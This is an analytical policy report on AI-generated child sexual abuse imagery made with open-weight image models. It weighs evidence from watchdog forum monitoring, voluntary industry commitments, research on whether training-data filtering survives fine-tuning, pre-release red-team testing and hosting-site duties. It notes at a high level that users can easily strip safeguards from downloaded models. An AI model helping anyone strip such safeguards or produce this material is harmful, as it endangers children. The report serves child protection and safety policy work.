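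Solaiman told the Lords that Hugging Face could take weights down from its platform. She also described the site's use of model cards, documents in which developers explain how they built and tested a model. These cards can help a careful user choose a model, but they had no fixed requirements and would not stop someone who wanted to misuse a model. Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's head of data science, suggested giving abusive models digital fingerprints, as child protection groups already do for images. That could help hosts recognise a banned derivative if someone uploaded it again. She said in December 2023 that nobody was doing this.

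In April 2024 Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human announced voluntary principles with ten companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). An eleventh company joined later. The signatories agreed to remove CSAM from training data, to address the risk of training on images of children alongside adult sexual content, and to test their models repeatedly within the law. They also promised to host models responsibly and to prevent their services from "scaling access to harmful tools". This last commitment is the most relevant to sites that offer fine-tuned derivatives.

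*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) was the first annual record of compliance. It relies on what the companies chose to disclose, and Thorn did not audit their answers. Google reported finding CSAM in datasets it was preparing in 2025, which suggests that screening still catches material that would otherwise reach a model. Meta noted that American law also limited its testing. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, had not yet introduced regular testing for CSAM.

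One signatory runs a site that hosts other people's models. It told Thorn that its terms prohibit CSAM, including AI-generated CSAM, and that it uses software and human reviewers to check requests to the models it runs on its own servers. The site labels images generated there with metadata, which users can remove, and Thorn found that it had not yet tested whether the labels would withstand deliberate misuse.

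Thorn compared companies' actions with their promises only if the companies agreed. Stability AI instead supplied a link to its own transparency report, so there is no outside assessment on record of the company whose models are most central to the dispute. Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face were not among the eleven signatories.

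## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

Both sides accept that offenders use open-weight image models and that nobody can recall one after release. They disagree about how much harm open release adds, whether safeguards and testing can reduce that harm, and who should be legally responsible.

### How much harm open release adds

The IWF's best evidence that openness itself matters comes from the dark web forums it monitors. Users there avoid hosted services because a company could trace them. Without open-weight models, they would have to accept that risk, find another method or stop. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, call the arrival of open-source diffusion models in 2021 and 2022 a "significant step-change" that enabled wider misuse. Portnoff works for Thorn, a child protection organisation, so the paper is not an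 outside check on the IWF's view.

People who join these forums tend to care about anonymity, which is also a strong reason to prefer a downloadable model, so observing the forums can overstate the share of offenders who use open models. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 people make AI CSAM, 300 with downloaded models and 700 with hosted services. If 100 of the first group post on a forum but only 10 of the second do, analysts will find that 91% of the people they observe use open models, when the true share is 30%. The real numbers are unknown. Forum bans on hosted services can add to the overstatement, because members who use those services have a reason to hide it.

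Counts of company reports could be biased in the opposite direction, making open models look less important than they are. A company can detect and report abuse on its own servers, but nobody else sees an image that someone makes offline and never shares. All 13 reports that Stability AI made to NCMEC in the year for which it published figures came from its hosted service.

The IWF's 2026 report also describes harm from tools that people can use without installing a model. These include chatbots and "nudify" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes.

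| Evidence | What the IWF found | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Dark web forums | Users favour downloadable models, and some forums ban people who try hosted services | How many offenders never join such forums |
| Report Remove, a UK service for under-18s | 21% of reports involved digitally altered images, including some made with AI or nudify apps | Which tools people used and which models those tools run |
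| One chatbot website, 2025 | 17 reports of AI CSAM in two months | Whether the chatbots made the images |
| A forum user's claim about Grok, January 2026 | Three criminal images out of 16 | Whether Grok made them |

The people using nudify apps are often children themselves. These children have little in common with the forum users who trade advice on avoiding surveillance. The IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims and the suspected offenders were 11 boys. It also cites a 2026 UK Safer Internet Centre survey in which 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual images or videos of others.

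However, nudify apps do not fit neatly on the hosted side of the comparison. *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, part of a July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes them as products built from open models. If an app runs an open-weight model on its own servers, open release contributed to the harm even though the user never downloaded the model. The app's operator is still a business that regulators can try to identify and shut down, unlike a person working alone offline.

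The Grok case involves a hosted tool from a major developer, but the evidence that the tool made illegal images is thin. In January 2026, users of a dark web forum claimed to have made sexual images of children with Grok Imagine, a tool from Elon Musk's xAI. The IWF's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) quoted its hotline head, Ngaire Alexander, as saying the criminal images appeared to come from the tool. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) added that the IWF had found nothing so clearly illegal from the Grok chatbot on X, Musk's social network. By March, the IWF was more cautious, reporting that one offender had shared 16 images, three of them criminal, and that it could not verify the claim that Grok had made them.

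Even if someone confirmed the claim, three images would reveal little about the scale of abuse. They would show that a large company's safeguards had failed, which matters because the IWF considers Grok easier for a beginner to use than many open models. Most users of these forums still appeared unwilling to try Grok because they thought using it could lead to their arrest.

Police could provide better evidence than forum monitoring because they seize devices from many kinds of offender. If forces recorded which tool and underlying model produced the images in a representative sample of cases, including those in schools, researchers could estimate the share made with open-weight models. Helplines could also ask callers which tools they used. The IWF reports that Stop It Now, a British helpline for people worried about their own behaviour, heard from twice as many people who view or make AI-generated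 abuse images as it had a year earlier.

That share would still not equal the harm added by open release, because some offenders would have used other tools if no open model had existed. The evidence so far supports the claim that open release gives cautious offenders a private tool that hosted services do not offer, which is narrower than what the IWF sometimes claims. It does not establish that most people who make AI CSAM use open models.

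### Whether safeguards last after release

A safeguard in an open-weight model has to keep working after users download and modify the model. Research on language models gives some grounds for optimism. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford on removing harmful material from training data. According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, this was over ten times more effective at resisting later tampering than defences added after training, and the models performed about as well as before. AISI found that users could easily undo current defences added after training.

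The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, repeats the tenfold figure but warns that filtering may also remove useful abilities. The figure compares two types of safeguard, so it does not show that a filtered model will stay safe indefinitely.

Results for image models are more discouraging. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) examined whether developers could prevent abuse by removing pictures of children from the training data. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested whether models could produce a harmless substitute, images of a child wearing glasses. They concluded that current filtering methods offer limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Filtering also made the models worse at producing lawful images related to children.

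The two sets of results may differ because the models need to learn different things. Dangerous technical advice depends on specialised knowledge that a developer can try to leave out of a language model. An image model can combine ordinary things it has learned separately, so there may be no equivalent material to remove.

This study does not settle the question for Stability AI, which filters out pornography instead of pictures of children. The harmless substitute may also be easier or harder to generate than the real material. The *International AI Safety Report* is more positive about filtering sexual content, calling it an increasingly effective way to make intimate images of people without their consent harder to produce.

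A higher barrier would deter some people with little skill or patience. But if one skilled person overcomes it and shares the modified model, many others can use it. How well a developer's filtering works therefore depends partly on how quickly hosting sites remove such models.

The UK's planned testing regime could produce much better evidence. Authorised testers could compare filtered and unfiltered versions of the same image model and measure how much time and skill misusing each one takes. They could publish the difference without revealing their methods. If filtering added only minutes of work, developers could hardly present it as a serious safeguard for open weights, but if it added months, the case for requiring it would be stronger.

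### What testing before release can achieve

AISI is helping to design the conditions for this testing, but warns in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that checks on base models before release "alone cannot fully prevent misuse". It expects offenders to keep trying to misuse models after release, particularly open-weight models that they can run on their own machines.

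Testing a model before its weights are released could still reveal that it produces CSAM in response to ordinary requests. It could also help a developer choose between two versions of a model, or decide to offer the model only as a hosted service. These uses don't require proof that a model "cannot be adapted", which is the standard in the IWF's proposals for an AI Bill.

A more demanding test would examine what the model can do after someone has altered it. AISI considers audits with full access to a model one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks, along with careful selection of training data. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss language models in 2025, it tested versions that it had altered to be harmful and reported that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. An equivalent test for CSAM would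 need legal authorisation and would give only a minimum estimate of the danger, because offenders may have more time than the testers and could find methods that the testers missed.

Some developers might prefer a staged release, in which they offer a hosted version and watch for misuse before publishing the weights. This would probably reveal attempts by careless users, but it would reveal much less about the forum users who worry the IWF most, because they avoid hosted services and would wait for the weights.

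Testing new models would have limited benefit because offenders could keep using those already in circulation, even if every later model passed a strict test. In the IWF's 2024 study, forum users linked to models that had apparently been trained on abuse imagery, and most of these were for older base models.

However, the IWF also saw offenders gradually move towards newer models, which suggests that they gain something from the change. Its analysts also think better video tools are attracting more offenders, which may help explain the surge in AI abuse videos in 2025. The IWF has not published which models made those videos. If many were made with newly released open-weight models, stopping or changing those releases might have prevented some of the increase, even though older image models remained available.

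The IWF could investigate how quickly offenders adopt new models by repeating its metadata study each year and recording when each identifiable model came out. Rapid adoption would support testing models before release. If offenders mostly stayed with old models, governments would do better to concentrate on hosting sites, apps and the offenders themselves.

### Who should carry the legal duty

The UK's image-generator offence covers models made or adapted for abuse, not general-purpose base models. It is uncertain how much AI CSAM the offence can prevent, because 70% of the forum images whose main model could be traced were made with models that anyone could download from a public site.

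The offence might cover some of the models and add-ons used to make the 70% of images. These could include public derivatives that someone adapted to create CSA images, and abuse-trained add-ons that an offender combined with a lawful public model. The offence also may not cover every model used for the other 30%, which is only an upper limit on the share of images made with abuse-trained models.

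The IWF may already have the data to narrow this range. Without naming the models or add-ons, it could publish how many of the 897 images came from base models, how many from derivatives and how many involved add-ons apparently trained on abuse imagery. The case for relying on a ban on purpose-built models would be weaker if a large share came from unmodified base models and stronger if a large share involved abusive add-ons.

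A duty on base-model developers would apply to decisions that affect every later copy of a model. Only the developer can choose the original training data or delay publication. But developers cannot supervise people who alter a model afterwards, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes accountability for harmful modifications as unclear. A national duty would also have little effect on foreign developers, even though people in that country can download their models.

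Lawmakers would have to define the duty carefully. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, another part of the 2024 report, notes that the models used for AI CSAM have far fewer than the ten billion parameters in the US definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could threaten security. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million. A law aimed at the largest and most expensive models would therefore not cover the image models in this dispute, while a rule that covered every small model could burden hobbyists and university researchers.

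Hosting sites can act on models that are already public, including derivatives that the original developer cannot control. The *International AI Safety Report* describes removal from these sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though determined ones can find copies elsewhere. This is a good reason to impose duties on hosts, but their scope matters. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* recommends removing models that are trained on CSAM or capable of creating it. Many general-purpose image models might count as "capable", so a law with that wording could restrict open release almost as much as a direct ban.

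In a protocol published in December 2025, AISI and Thorn asked developers to reduce the risk that people can prompt or adapt their models to make CSAM, and suggested that hosts use monitoring, access controls and procedures for responding to misuse. In January 2026, the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether it would make these recommendations mandatory for all AI developers, as recorded in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act, which passed in April, did not require developers to test their models.

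The government also relies on an older law, the Online Safety Act. The Home Office's *Crime* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, lists the Act's illegal content duties among the government's measures against misuse of AI, "including open-source models". Those duties apply to online services, so they may cover a site that spreads abusive material but not a model running on a private computer. The NSPCC wants generative AI services to have a further duty of care, which could cover nudify apps and chatbots that the forum evidence largely misses.

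On present evidence, the case for making hosts remove abusive derivatives is stronger than the case for making developers guarantee that nobody can misuse a base model. Hosts can comply with a removal duty, and it places little burden on lawful users. It would not make a developer's choice of training data any safer, so it complements rather than replaces a modest duty on developers. Researchers could judge its effect by checking whether images made with a particular derivative become rarer on forums after the main sites remove that derivative.

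### Abuse imagery in the wider open-weights debate

The NTIA's 2024 report found that open models increased the marginal risk of CSAM and non-consensual sexual images compared with both closed models and older technology. The agency still recommended that the US government monitor the risks rather than restrict the weights of models then available. It thought restrictions could hinder research and push investment abroad, and might achieve little if other countries continued to allow open release.

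The NTIA's report cites the IWF's 2023 research three times, on the harm to victims, nudify apps and the realism of AI CSAM. It gives no source for its statement that open models generate most CSAM and non-consensual sexual imagery. For its conclusion on marginal risk, it cites Kapoor and colleagues, whose detailed analysis concerned images of adults. The IWF therefore supplied some of the report's evidence of harm, but the citations do not show that the IWF shaped the recommendation on open weights.

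The *International AI Safety Report* discusses abuse imagery separately from its main discussion of open weights. In its passage on sexual images of minors, it cites Thiel's study of LAION-5B and a later Stanford study, but not the IWF, and says the overall prevalence of such activity is unclear. Its chapter on open-weight models makes two of the IWF's main points, that releases are irreversible and that users can remove safeguards, but applies them to malicious use in general.

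UK bodies use the IWF's work more directly. The government published IWF figures with its testing proposal and named the charity as a possible tester. In its account of AI CSAM, AISI cites the IWF's 2024 count of criminal images on one forum. That count supports AISI's claim that the problem is serious but does not compare open models with hosted ones. In its general guidance on open weights, AISI takes its examples of harmful training data from cyber-attacks and biological threats. It calls open-weight systems the "lifeblood" of open research, and also lists keeping the weights of high-risk systems private as one way to prevent harm.
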